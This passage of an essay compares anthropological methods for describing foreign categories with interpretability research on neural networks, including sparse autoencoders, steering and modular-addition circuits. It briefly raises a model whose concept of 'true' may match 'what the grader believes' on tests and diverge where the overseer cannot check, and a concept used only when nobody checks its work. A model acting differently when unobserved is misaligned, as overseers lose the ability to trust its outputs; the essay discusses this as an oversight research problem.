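When ethnographers explain a category through incidents, readers have to infer its boundary. They can instead use componential analysis to try to state the boundary, by finding the smallest set of distinctions that separates each word from its neighbours. Ward Goodenough's *Componential Analysis* illustrates the method with the English word "uncle". The analyst lists the relatives the word covers, such as a mother's brother and a father's sister's husband, and then looks for what they share. Goodenough finds five conditions. An uncle is male, is two steps away in the family tree, is not a direct ancestor or descendant, belongs to an older generation, and is linked to the speaker by marriage, if at all, only in that older generation. The analyst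 can test these conditions by changing one at a time. A female relative who meets the other four conditions is an aunt, and a relative in a younger generation who meets the other four is a nephew.

The method also keeps analysts from sorting foreign words into English groups. In Trukese, a language of Micronesia, the word for whale belongs under *iik*, along with the words for most of what English speakers call fish. Trukese seems to have no group corresponding to "animal".

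The kinship terms of Moala, an island in Fiji, are harder to explain because they separate some relatives who share a term in English and group others who don't.

| Relative | Sex differences between siblings in the parents' generation | Moala term | English term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Father's brother | 0 | *tamaqu*, also used for father | uncle |
| Mother's sister | 0 | *tinaqu*, also used for mother | aunt |
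| Mother's brother | 1 | *vugoqu* | uncle |
| Father's sister | 1 | *vugoqu* | aunt |

Anthropologists usually explained such systems by a division of society into two intermarrying halves, or by a rule that people marry their cross-cousins, the children of a mother's brother or a father's sister. Moala has no such halves, and it prohibits marriage with a close cross-cousin. Goodenough diagrammed every relationship in the published data and found that the classification depends on whether a count is odd or even. The count is the number of brother–sister pairs in the chain linking two people, excluding the youngest generation, plus the number of marriages in that generation. People can classify a distant relative without counting if they both know how they are related to a third person. Two even relationships or two odd ones combine to make an even relationship, and one of each makes an odd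 one. For example, my cross-cousin is odd to me, and his cross-cousins, who include my own brothers, are even to me.

Moala has no word for "relative connected by an even count", and Goodenough notes that it also has none for "relative of my own generation", although its vocabulary depends on that grouping. Contrasts between named categories can thus reveal unnamed ones. Berlin, Breedlove and Raven (1968) argued similarly in *Covert Categories and Folk Taxonomies* that Tzeltal speakers classify some plants into groups that have no name.

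To explain a category that has no equivalent, ethnographers need to compare cases that differ in the right ways. Harold Conklin's *Hanunóo Color Categories* (1955) describes a people of the Philippine island of Mindoro who have no word for colour and ask instead how a thing looks. Of their four most general terms, which seem at first to mean black, white, red and green, two also convey moisture or dryness. *Latuy*, the "green" term, implies that something is wet, fresh or juicy, and *rara'*, the "red" term, goes with dryness. A shiny, wet piece of freshly cut bamboo is *latuy* even though it is brown. The painted chips of the World Color Survey could not reveal this, because they are all equally dry.

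The most damaging objection is that many sets of contrasts will fit the same words. Robbins Burling, in *Cognition and Componential Analysis* (1964), complained that some anthropologists had noticed alternative solutions but none had considered how many were logically possible. Four terms, for example, can be split into two groups in seven ways. Each split is a possible two-way contrast, so there are 2⁷ = 128 possible selections of contrasts. Of these, 96 distinguish every term from every other, and 19 of the 96 contain no redundant contrast. With five terms, 31,692 selections distinguish every term. These figures assume that each contrast applies to every term, but real analyses often use contrasts that apply only to some.

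Burling asked in his subtitle whether such analyses were "God's truth or hocus-pocus", and he leaned heavily towards hocus-pocus. According to Public Anthropology's *American Anthropologist 1964*, he asked what the cognitive difference between a hemlock and a spruce was supposed to be, and whether a cedar counts as an evergreen if evergreens have needles. He advised anthropologists to show how people apply words to things and to stop claiming they had found the structure of people's thought.

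The count overstates the practical problem, because most of the logical possibilities are unnatural. Kirk and Boyd began with 4,140 possible ways of grouping siblings under words and cut them to 146 by making assumptions about what a concept can be like. The 23 Polynesian languages in their sample used only five of these. They counted possible vocabularies, not analyses of one vocabulary, but the result shows how much a few reasonable constraints can exclude. Goodenough observed that rival analyses of kinship terms usually agree about the broadest distinctions and differ on finer ones. Burling's point still holds in a narrower form, since an analysis can predict every use of a word and still be wrong about how speakers decide to use it. An overseer who has only a model's outputs faces the same problem, although steering offers a further test that kinship analysts did not have.

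### Paraphrasing in very simple words

A definition built from technical terms may only introduce other words that need explaining. If an explanation of a Russian emotion uses the word "melancholy", the reader brings in everything English speakers associate with it. The linguist Anna Wierzbicka tries to avoid this by writing definitions in a small vocabulary that she believes every language can express exactly. The vocabulary has grown to about 65 items, including "I", "someone", "good", "want", "know", "happen" and "because".

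*Semantics, Culture, and Cognition* (1992) applies the method to *toska*, which dictionaries translate as melancholy, yearning, anguish or boredom. In its paraphrase, a person who feels *toska* thinks "I want something good to happen", then "I don't know what", then "I know: it cannot happen", and feels something because of this.

Each line of the paraphrase can be checked against usage. The second line separates *toska* from missing a friend, because people who miss a friend know exactly what they want, and the third separates it from hope. A critic has to say which line is wrong, which is harder to do with a gloss like "a kind of melancholy". But the four lines leave out a lot, including when a Russian would admit to *toska* and how a friend should respond.

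The method also depends on the simple words being universal. Wierzbicka's list includes "one" and "two". If Frank and colleagues are right that Pirahã has no word for any exact quantity, at least those two items fail. Most definitions would be unaffected because they do not use numbers, but the example shows that every word on the list needs its own evidence.

### Describing what an action means

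Some categories depend on what people are doing with a gesture or remark, so a list of visible properties will miss them. In *Thick Description* (1973), Clifford Geertz borrowed an example from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Two boys rapidly close their right eyelids, one because of a twitch and the other to wink at a friend. A third boy parodies the wink by doing it badly, and he may have practised in front of a mirror. A camera would record almost the same movement each time. A thin description covers only the movement, while a thick description identifies it as a twitch, a wink, a parody or a rehearsal. To write a thick description, an ethnographer has to know the code that makes a closed eyelid a signal and whom the boy means to fool or amuse.

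Thick description still has to be written in somebody's terms. In *"From the Native's Point of View"* (1974), Geertz borrowed the psychoanalyst Heinz Kohut's distinction between experience-near and experience-distant concepts. People use experience-near concepts, such as "love", without effort to say what they and their neighbours feel or do. Specialists use experience-distant concepts, such as the psychoanalytic term "object cathexis", for their own purposes. The difference is one of degree. Geertz thought an ethnographer needed both, since using only experience-near concepts would produce an account of witchcraft "as written by a witch", and using only experience-distant ones would produce an account "as written by a geometer".

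Geertz's treatment of the Balinese word *lek* combines experience-near and experience-distant concepts. Translators had usually rendered the word as "shame", but Geertz argued that "stage fright" was closer. He used an experience-distant theory, that the Balinese treat social life as the performance of fixed roles, to explain an experience-near fear that the performance will go wrong and the individual behind the role will show. English speakers know stage fright from the stage, and the theory helps them imagine it in everyday social life. Coordinates and activation statistics describe a model's concept only in experience-distant terms. They can be exact and still leave an overseer with no idea what the concept does for the model.

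### Keeping the mismatch in view

"Stage fright" works as a translation because Geertz explains how the Balinese case differs from the English one. A translation can mislead more when it seems to need no explanation. Eduardo Viveiros de Castro gives an example in *Perspectival Anthropology and the Method of Controlled Equivocation* (2004). The Cashinahua of western Amazonia may address a friendly outsider as *txai*, and Brazilians have taken the word to mean "brother". But a Cashinahua man uses the word for a cross-cousin or a brother-in-law, actual or potential, and not for his brother.

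Both words are friendly, so the mistake goes unnoticed. Brothers are related because they have the same parents. Brothers-in-law are related through a woman to whom each has a different relation, since she is one man's sister and the other's wife. Calling a stranger "brother" treats him as the same as the speaker, while calling him "brother-in-law" offers friendship and keeps the difference between them.

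Viveiros de Castro calls a mismatch of this kind an equivocation. He recommends that the translator control it rather than try to remove it by finding a better English word. The translator does this by keeping both meanings in front of the reader and explaining how they differ, so that the reader questions their own idea of what relates people. The subscript that Hewitt and colleagues attach to a model's "sentiment" is a first step, but the difference still has to be explained.

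Power partly determines whose language has to change in such an encounter. Talal Asad, in *The Concept of Cultural Translation in British Social Anthropology* (1986), argued that the languages of formerly colonized peoples are "weaker" than English in the sense that they are more likely to be forced to adapt. Ethnographers write for academic readers in their own language, and they often claim to know what people implicitly mean better than those people could say it themselves. Those people can rarely reply, and the published account may later affect how they understand their own past.

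Evans-Pritchard begins his chapter by stating that witches, as the Azande conceive them, clearly cannot exist. His descriptions of Zande reasoning do not depend on that claim, but it establishes his own view of the world as the standard from the start. The two views still conflict in the South Sudanese courts that Braak studied. Customary courts punish people for witchcraft, while statutory judges and United Nations officials regard the same people as victims of human rights abuses, so the choice of vocabulary affects who goes to prison.

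Asad's argument suggests that translation errors will survive wherever nobody who knows better can object. It does not show that any particular translation is false, since a powerful translator can be right. Errors in human labels for a model's features are especially likely to survive, because the model takes no part in writing or correcting the labels.

### What Quine's rabbit shows

The philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine asked whether even a perfect fieldworker could settle what a foreign word means. In *Word and Object* (1960), he imagined a linguist with no dictionary or interpreter. A rabbit runs past, and a local speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist guesses that the word means "rabbit" and tests the guess by asking "Gavagai?" in many situations. Suppose people say yes whenever a rabbit is present and no otherwise.

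The evidence fits "rabbit", "undetached rabbit part" and "rabbit stage" (a brief slice of a rabbit's life) equally well. Whenever one of these is present, so are the others, and pointing can't distinguish them. The linguist might point to an ear and then to a foot and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that. A yes favours "rabbit" only if the local expression translated as "is the same as" really has that meaning. If it means "belongs with", a yes fits rabbit parts too. The linguist can accommodate any answer that doesn't fit a translation by changing the translation of another word. Quine concluded that two complete translation manuals could fit everything speakers would ever say and still conflict, with no further fact to make one of them correct.

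The linguist can still quickly rule out some translations, such as "tree", and Quine accepted that the whole utterance could be matched fairly well to the situations that prompt it. He applied the same reasoning to speakers of the same language. Many philosophers accept that the evidence leaves the choice of translation open but deny that this means there is no correct one. In practice, fieldworkers reasonably assume that other people notice whole animals as they do, but an overseer has less reason to assume this about a neural network.

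Demichelis (2024), in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, applies the argument to an image classifier that appeared to recognize wolves but was responding to snow, because all the wolves in its training photographs stood in snow. In Demichelis's view, this is the linguist's problem, because the label "wolf" doesn't indicate which part of a picture the word refers to.

The comparison is only partly right, because a photograph of a wolf on grass, or of snow with no wolf, would separate the two meanings, whereas no photograph can separate a rabbit from its undetached parts. The classifier simply lacked varied examples. Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin built it that way on purpose for *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016), to test a tool that highlights the parts of an image that most affect a decision. Of 27 students, 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue before seeing the highlighted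 images, and 25 did afterwards.

For oversight, the worrying cases are pairs of concepts that differ in important ways but cannot be distinguished by more behavioural evidence of the same kind. For example, "true" and "what the person grading the answers believes" may give the same answer on every test example and different answers later, in cases the overseer cannot check.

Demichelis also draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein, who argued that people learn words through use and that no rule can fully determine its own application. Demichelis plausibly concludes that researchers can interpret a neural network only partially and cannot make it completely transparent. He insists that partial interpretations are still useful and that society should demand them. But he also says that it makes no sense to ask what influence a given neuron has on a decision. Steering can answer that question even if the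 neuron's meaning remains uncertain.

### Linguistic anthropology and language models

Jones, Satran and Satyanarayan (2025), in *Toward Cultural Interpretability*, propose using linguistic anthropology to study language models. They start from the linguist Dell Hymes's idea of communicative competence, the ability to speak in ways that suit the culture and the occasion. They argue that a chatbot that can hold a conversation must have learned something about these conventions as well as grammar.

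Their test case is a notorious 2023 conversation between the journalist Kevin Roose and Microsoft's Bing chatbot, code-named Sydney. Roose pressed it to reveal hidden wishes, and it eventually produced declarations of love for him. Many commentators treated this as a malfunction. Jones and colleagues examine the transcript as they would a human conversation, without assuming anything about inner states on either side.

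They find that much of the output followed American conventions of politeness. When Roose asked for the code name, the chatbot refused with an apology and a reason, as English speakers usually do to soften a refusal. Roose repeatedly ignored its questions without apologizing. When the system deleted a list of destructive acts it had just produced, Roose called this a safety override. In conversation analysis, the deletion resembles a repair, an attempt to correct something that has gone wrong in the conversation. Rejecting a repair commonly starts an argument, and the chatbot's angry replies came after Roose pressed it to continue.

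The chatbot also introduced its declaration of love conventionally, by asking Roose whether it could tell him a secret. Later, Roose accused it of "love-bombing", or overwhelming someone with affection to manipulate them. The chatbot copied the structure of his sentence but replaced "love-bombing" with "love-learning", then went on to "love-teach" and "love-grow". Jones and colleagues see this as a creative use of repetition, which is common in arguments and between lovers.

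They suggest three subjects for further work. The first is how far a model's conversational habits are specific to a culture. Chat interfaces make people take turns, for example, while speakers of Kaluli in Papua New Guinea prefer to overlap. The second is which varieties of a language a model can use and when it should use them. The third is indexicality, the way a choice of words signals a relationship or social identity apart from their literal meaning.

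The proposal concerns how models use language more than what happens inside them. Jones and colleagues infer from one transcript that the model represents politeness and other conventions, and they acknowledge that their explanations of particular replies are conjecture without a way to inspect its workings. Linguists had also named these conventions long before. But some features may seem nameless to an overseer without linguistic training because only specialists know their names. A programmer might be puzzled by a feature active on both "Can I tell you a secret?" and "Guess what happened today", but a conversation analyst would recognize both as pre-sequences, remarks used to ask permission to begin something else.

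## Finding a model category before anyone can name it

A conversation analyst can supply the word "pre-sequence" once someone has noticed the feature and collected examples. When specialists have no name for a feature either, researchers have to find the category some other way. Most of their methods are little help, because they start from a word.

### What a search by label can find

To build a concept activation vector, researchers collect images of a concept such as stripes and train a simple classifier to separate the network's activations for those images from its activations for other images. They then measure how strongly the resulting direction affects the network's classification of an image as a zebra. Network Dissection, another method for image models, compares individual neurons with a fixed list of objects, parts, textures, materials and colours. Persona vectors begin with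 a written description of a character trait.

Researchers can estimate how many human concepts a model has by testing for them, but these tests don't show how many of the model's concepts humans have. If researchers test for 1,000 human concepts and find 900, the model could have 1,000 concepts in total or a million.

Sparse autoencoders find features without using labels, but a language model then describes those features in human words. Each description is scored on how well it predicts the feature's activity on new passages. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) point out in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* that such labels are based entirely on when a feature is active, not on how it affects the model's behaviour. The labelling model also always writes something, so it will give an unfamiliar category the nearest familiar phrase.

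The scores at least show where the phrases fit badly. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) reports an average score of 0.72 for one small model, with a quarter of the explanations below 0.62. Guessing would score 0.5. The low-scoring features are an obvious place to look for unnamed concepts, but some will score low only because the tool explained them badly.

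### More distinctions than descriptions

A counting argument by Pierucci and colleagues gives one reason to expect that some categories can't be labeled. In an idealized model with infinitely many states, some groups of states have no finite description, and we can construct such a group. We put all the descriptions in a numbered list and give some of the states the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on. We then build a group that includes state 1 exactly when description 1 leaves it out, state 2 exactly when description 2 leaves it out, and so on down the list. This group differs from every described group in at least one state, so nothing on the list describes it. Adding this recipe to the language as a description of the group would only produce a longer list, which would miss another group.

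Real networks have finitely many states, so any group of states can be described, but the description may be very long. Forty neurons that can only be on or off have 2⁴⁰ states, about 1.1 trillion. Recording whether each state belongs to a group takes one bit per state, or 137 gigabytes in total, and most groups have no description much shorter than that. Groups with a short description, such as "more than half the neurons are on", are extremely rare.

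The same figures apply to a tray of 40 coins, which has no concepts, so the number of possible distinctions doesn't show how many a model uses. Pierucci and colleagues also cite theorems showing that large enough networks can approximate a very broad class of functions, whether or not people can understand those functions. The theorems remove one reason to think unnamed concepts are impossible, but they don't show what training produces.

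There is also a limit on how strange a used distinction can be, because a real network's code and weights are a finite description of whatever it computes. For a model with eight billion 16-bit weights, that description is about 16 gigabytes. An overseer would need a much shorter one in terms they can use, and no counting argument can settle whether it exists.

### Davidson's objection to untranslatable schemes

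In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), the philosopher Donald Davidson argued against the idea of a completely foreign set of concepts. People who believe in such schemes usually say a scheme organizes the world or fits it. Davidson replied that organizing requires several things to organize. Organizing a closet, for example, means arranging the things in it, such as shirts and shoes, so an empty closet can't be organized. If people with a supposedly foreign scheme organize things that we can also pick out, we already share many of their concepts.

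Davidson thought that defining a scheme by how it fits the world doesn't help either, because a theory that fits all possible evidence is simply true. A wholly foreign scheme would then be a language whose sentences are largely true but that nobody could translate. He thought we can't understand truth in a language apart from translation. For example, we say that the German sentence "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white, and "snow is white" is its English translation. He also noticed that writers who claim a scheme is untranslatable then explain it in English, as the linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf did with Hopi.

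The argument may make reality depend too much on our abilities. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel imagined people whose minds never develop beyond those of nine-year-olds. They could not understand Maxwell's equations or Gödel's theorem, and a philosopher among them who declared that nothing was beyond their understanding would be wrong. We may likewise be unable to understand things that some other mind could.

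Claims about language models can usually be more modest, because the models learn from human writing and much of their content is easy to translate. Translation is likely to fail only partially, as it does with *serandu* and *txai*. In Davidson's example of partial failure, a companion watches a ketch sail past and calls it a "yawl". He may have misjudged the position of the smaller mast, or he may use the word differently. We can decide which only by assuming that he is right about most other things. Davidson concluded that there is no sharp line between a difference in concepts and a difference in beliefs. He did not deny that there are differences, and on his account a large shared background makes it possible to state them clearly.

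Davidson's argument therefore doesn't rule out a local unnamed concept, but the difficulty about the yawl remains. If the "sentiment neuron" is active on sarcastic praise, the model may have a category that includes sarcasm, or it may have an ordinary category of praise and have failed to detect the sarcasm. Researchers can look for signs of the second explanation elsewhere in the model, for example by checking whether it replies as if the remark were sincere. They can also change the neuron's activity, which gives them a kind of evidence that isn't available to Davidson's interpreter, who has only speech and behaviour to go on.

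### Locating a structure before interpreting it

Biologists can identify units in the calls of sperm whales and describe their rhythm and tempo, though much of what the calls do remains unknown. Pierucci and colleagues want interpretability researchers to work in the same order. They propose a search that starts with designation, which means settling what structure is under study. Only after that is complete would researchers attempt interpretation, which means explaining the structure in human terms.

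It begins by isolating a candidate without using labels, perhaps a direction, a region or a pattern spread over several layers. Researchers then check that the candidate recurs across prompts and datasets, and preferably that a different method finds it too. After that they intervene. If Z is the candidate's value and Y is some measurable result, they look for a change δ such that

P(Y | do(Z = z + δ)) ≠ P(Y | do(Z = z)),

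where "do" means that somebody has set the value instead of waiting for it to occur. Y can be a refusal or a choice of tool, but it can also be something with no obvious point, such as whether the first and fifteenth words of the output both contain the letter *a*.

Pushing a network hard in any direction tends to change its output, so researchers have to compare a candidate direction with random directions of matched strength on the same inputs. Removing a structure, which researchers call ablation, needs similar care because setting its value to zero does not always remove it, just as zero degrees Celsius does not mean an absence of heat. Anyone who tries thousands of candidates will find some striking effects by chance, so Pierucci and colleagues recommend choosing the candidate on one set of data and testing it on another, with the procedure fixed in advance.

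They suggest measuring the result with a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. For example, suppose random directions change the model's choice of tool in 10 per cent of runs, and the rival hypothesis is that the candidate changes it in 30 per cent. If the choice changes in 6 of 20 runs, the ratio is

(0.3⁶ × 0.7¹⁴) / (0.1⁶ × 0.9¹⁴) ≈ 22,

so the data are about 22 times as likely if the candidate has a specific effect. A full analysis would average over many possible sizes of effect.

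*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) shows why the controls matter. Removing the direction that a truth probe reads flipped the model's behaviour on 18.1 per cent of statements. Removing 16 of a sparse autoencoder's 16,384 features, chosen because they both aligned with the probe and influenced the output, flipped 12.1 per cent. Removing the 16 features closest to the probe's direction flipped 6.8 per cent, and removing 16 random features flipped 0.7 per cent. The features that best match a readable signal are therefore not necessarily the ones that most affect the model's behaviour.

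Random features can be too easy a comparison if they are rarely active, so *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) used controls that were active about as often and as strongly as the selected features. Removing the selected features lowered accuracy by 4.3 to 82.1 percentage points across all 12 combinations of task and autoencoder type.

Researchers can map a candidate that passes by measuring how many dimensions it occupies, which other structures lie near it, and whether combining two structures reliably gives a third. They try to put it into words only after this mapping. Pierucci and colleagues take labels that stay weak or keep changing as the sign of a concept outside human understanding, provided the structure and its effects stay the same.

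Even a clean intervention supports only a limited claim. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use the example of a direction that changes how often a model refuses requests. The experiment shows that intervening on this direction changes refusal under the conditions tested, but not that the direction is *the* refusal mechanism or that the intervention will work on new kinds of prompt. What researchers can discover also depends on their instruments, just as it takes a magnet to distinguish a magnetized iron filing from an unmagnetized one that looks and weighs the same.

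The search has produced no discoveries so far. Pierucci and colleagues list hypothetical examples of what it might find, including an "echoid" that makes distant words share a spelling feature, a "latent attractor" that draws unrelated inputs into one region of activation space, and a "crystalloid" formed by many interacting agents. They recognize that the echoid would be describable, since a single sentence captures it. They also ask what lies halfway between love and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. A model represents each as a list of numbers, and any two such lists have a midpoint. Pierucci and colleagues agree that the midpoint is interesting only if the model does something systematic with it.

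### A network that adds by going round in circles

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and his co-workers studied a one-layer network that had learned to add whole numbers modulo 113 without being told how. In this kind of addition, numbers wrap round as they do on a clock, so 60 + 58 gives 5 instead of 118. The researchers noticed repeating patterns in the network's internal numbers and used Fourier analysis, which breaks a pattern into waves, to work out its method.

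The network places each number on a circle and adds angles. A clock face shows the idea. Nine o'clock is at 270 degrees and five hours is a turn of 150. The sum is 420 degrees, which is the same position as 60 degrees, or two o'clock. A network has no protractor, but it can store the sine and cosine of each angle and combine them by multiplication:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

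For 270 and 150 degrees, these give 0 × (−0.866) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5 and (−1) × (−0.866) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.866, which are the cosine and sine of 60 degrees.

To choose an answer, the network in effect scores each candidate c by cos(w(a + b − c)), where w is the angle between one number and the next. The score is highest when c is correct. With 113 numbers on one circle, though, the neighbours of the correct answer score almost as well. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains how the network avoids mistakes, which is by using several circles with different step sizes. On a second circle, each step might cover 35/113 of a full turn. For 60 + 58, adding the scores from the two circles separates the right answer from its rivals:

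| Candidate answer | Score on a circle with steps of 1/113 of a turn | Score on a circle with steps of 35/113 of a turn | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 6 | 0.998 | −0.367 | 0.63 |
| 47 | −0.692 | 0.998 | 0.31 |

On the second circle, numbers that seem unrelated are close together. The number 5 is next to 47 and 76, and a short arc starting at 5 contains 5, 47, 89 and 18. No everyday word covers that group, and someone labelling a neuron that was active on those four numbers would probably call it noise. But the formula specifies exactly which numbers belong together and what the network does with them, so the group is a describable concept in the terms used here.

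The case also passes most of the proposed tests. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), Nanda's group found three to eight step sizes in such networks and confirmed their account by ablation. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) reports such wave patterns in every training run from a random start. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the formula's products inside an image generator that receives pictures representing two numbers and draws the answer. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) notes that similar patterns occur in large language models doing arithmetic.

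A good test of a description is whether somebody can build the thing from it. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a simple two-layer network can be built this way, without training. If its weights are set to cosine waves with suitably matched random starting points, the probability that it answers correctly approaches 1 as the network gets wider.

However, "it adds angles" is not the right description of every such network. Work from 2023 by Ziqian Zhong and co-workers found a second method, which they called the "pizza" to distinguish it from the "clock". As *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) sets out, a pizza circuit adds the two points on the circle directly, without multiplying:

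(cos x, sin x) + (cos y, sin y) = 2 cos((x − y)/2) × (cos((x + y)/2), sin((x + y)/2)).

The result points at half the total angle, so later layers can still recover the sum, but the signal vanishes when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle. Clock and pizza circuits can occur in the same network. An overseer who correctly identified the circles but looked no further might therefore be wrong about which algorithm the network uses.

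Modular addition is also an unusually easy case. The task has an exact definition, mathematicians had worked out the relevant theory two centuries earlier, and the network is tiny. The case shows that a nameless category can have a complete description, but it tells us little about how often that will happen in a model that writes essays. By contrast, nobody has found a formula that fully describes AlphaZero's chess concepts.

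### Patterns in images that people do not notice

A change too small for people to notice can make an image classifier switch from a confident "dog" to a confident "cat". Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Andrew Ilyas and his co-workers argued that the network was responding to real patterns in the data, whereas many researchers had thought such errors were a defect in the network.

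They defined a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. With two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is above zero, which means f(x) tends to have the same sign as the label. It is robust if it stays useful after an opponent makes the most damaging small change allowed to each image. A feature can be useful without being robust, and people may not notice such a feature.

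In one experiment, they used photographs from ten classes. They altered each training picture slightly so that an existing network would assign it to another class, then labelled it as that class. To a person, many labels looked wrong, with dogs labelled "cat". A new network trained only on these pictures still classified about 63 per cent of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. In a harder version, a fixed rule determined each false label from the true one, so a network that learned from the visible object would get ordinary photographs wrong. Accuracy was still about 44 per cent. The new network must have learned patterns in the tiny alterations that also occur in ordinary photographs.

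This is some of the best evidence that networks use predictive patterns people don't notice, but later work narrowed the conclusion. In 2019, Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that teach a new network nothing about ordinary images, so some adversarial examples are just bugs. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), Ang Li and co-workers found that the non-robust patterns lost most of their usefulness for networks trained in other ways, such as by filling in hidden parts of a picture. The patterns may therefore reflect one style of training more than the world itself.

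People are also slightly sensitive to these patterns. Vijay Veerabadran and co-workers (2023) showed participants pairs of altered pictures and asked, for instance, which looked more like a cat. The participants chose the picture altered towards "cat" slightly more often than chance, even when the changes were very small. This is far from having a concept of the patterns. Researchers can produce the patterns on demand and measure their effects but cannot say what they are, which makes the patterns reasonable candidates for opaque concepts. But the experiments establish only the combined influence of many patterns, and nobody has shown that a network treats them as a single category.

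The philosopher Cameron Buckner suggested in 2020 that some of these patterns are artefacts, and compared them to the Doppler effect. A siren drops in pitch as it passes a listener because of their relative motion, and someone who understands the effect can use it to measure speed. Similarly, a pattern can come from the way a network processes images and still carry information. The tools researchers use to examine networks also produce artefacts.

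### When the tool produces the strangeness

The features a sparse autoencoder finds depend partly on the random numbers, or seed, used to start its training. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the seed. They counted a feature as shared if both its sets of weights, one for reading activations and one for rebuilding them, closely matched those of a single feature in the other autoencoder. In Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, only 30 per cent of features were shared. In the much smaller Pythia 160M, 42 per cent were shared, and after nine training runs about 35 per cent of features still appeared in only one run.

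Some of the unmatched features had convincing explanations. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865. Its nearest counterpart in the other autoencoder seemed to concern characters inside longer words. A convincing explanation is therefore poor evidence that another run would find the same feature.

The features an autoencoder learns depend on its size as well as its random seed. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, illustrate this with a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A small autoencoder might learn six features, one for each colour and each shape, and use two of them to represent a blue square. A larger one can learn nine, one for each combination, and represent the blue square with a single feature. Training rewards having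 few features active, so it can push the larger autoencoder towards a "blue square" feature even if the model keeps colour and shape separate. Leask and colleagues also broke down the features of a large autoencoder and found that one for Einstein was close to a sum of features for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others.

"Blue square" and "Einstein" are easy to recognize. If an autoencoder instead merged a style of legal citation, a position in the sentence, and a run of capital letters, the result would have no name and no obvious meaning. It would look like an alien concept, even though the model might use only the familiar parts.

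A deeper reason data alone can't settle the matter is that different sets of concepts can predict the same observations. Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, give an example with only two observable states, u and v, which occur equally often. In one account, the model has concept *a* three-quarters of the time and concept *b* the rest. Concept *a* produces u two times in three and v otherwise, while *b* always produces v. In another account, the concepts are *c* and *d*, which are equally common, and *c* always produces u while *d* always produces v. Both accounts predict the observed frequencies exactly. When v occurs, however, *a* and *b* are equally likely under the first account, while the concept is certainly *d* under the second. Burling's complaint about kinship terms applies again, and more observations of the same kind will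 not show which account is right.

Sparse autoencoders often miss features that researchers have deliberately built into test data. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features, some common and most rare. All four types of autoencoder tested reproduced about 71 per cent of the variation in the activations. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, nearly all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43 per cent.

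They then compared fully trained autoencoders for real language models with versions in which some parts were fixed at random values or had to stay close to them. The restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the fully trained ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of editing the model's knowledge. In one of the restricted versions, directions could still move up to about 37 degrees from their random starting points, so they were not entirely random. Even so, the results suggest that a good label and a successful edit do not prove that a feature belongs to the model.

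Some features also have little effect on a model's output. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) examined features for names in sentences where a model has to work out who receives something. Removing one feature weakened the model's preference for the matching name, but with fifteen removed at once it still answered 98 per cent of prompts correctly. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), removing the most active features from a puzzle-solving network did no more damage than removing random ones. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) found that a feature for the same word-piece could be necessary in one family of autoencoders and redundant in another, so the choice of tool can change the result.

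Discarding everything that fails to recur would be a mistake, though. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, changing only the random seed. About 52 per cent of the features reappeared in nearly every run, and about 10 per cent in almost none. The unstable features were mostly active on superficial things such as punctuation and word fragments. Removing four times as many unstable features as stable ones still harmed the model's predictions much less.

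Together, however, the unstable features occupied much the same region of activation space in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data. They placed 20 known features in a single plane, and the autoencoders found the plane but divided it differently each time. In such a case, researchers should designate the plane rather than try to interpret one of its unstable directions, which depend on the random seed.

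They also trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Automatic labelling could still give the resulting features high scores, but hardly any of them recurred from seed to seed. Repeating the extraction is therefore a much better safeguard against imaginary concepts than reading the labels. However, it favours common features, so a concept that a model uses only rarely, such as when nobody is checking its work, might fail to recur because the autoencoder saw too few examples of it.

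## Describing model states in words that already exist

After researchers locate a structure in a model, or pick a moment in its processing to study, they still need a description that an overseer can read. In 2026 Anthropic published two methods that turn a single activation into words. The Jacobian lens returns a ranked list of words and word fragments, and a natural language autoencoder returns a few short paragraphs. Both use only existing vocabulary, unlike the approach of training a new word to stand for a concept and asking the model what the word means. Both also give a number for how much of the activation the words account for, which readers can easily overinterpret.

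### A lens made of words

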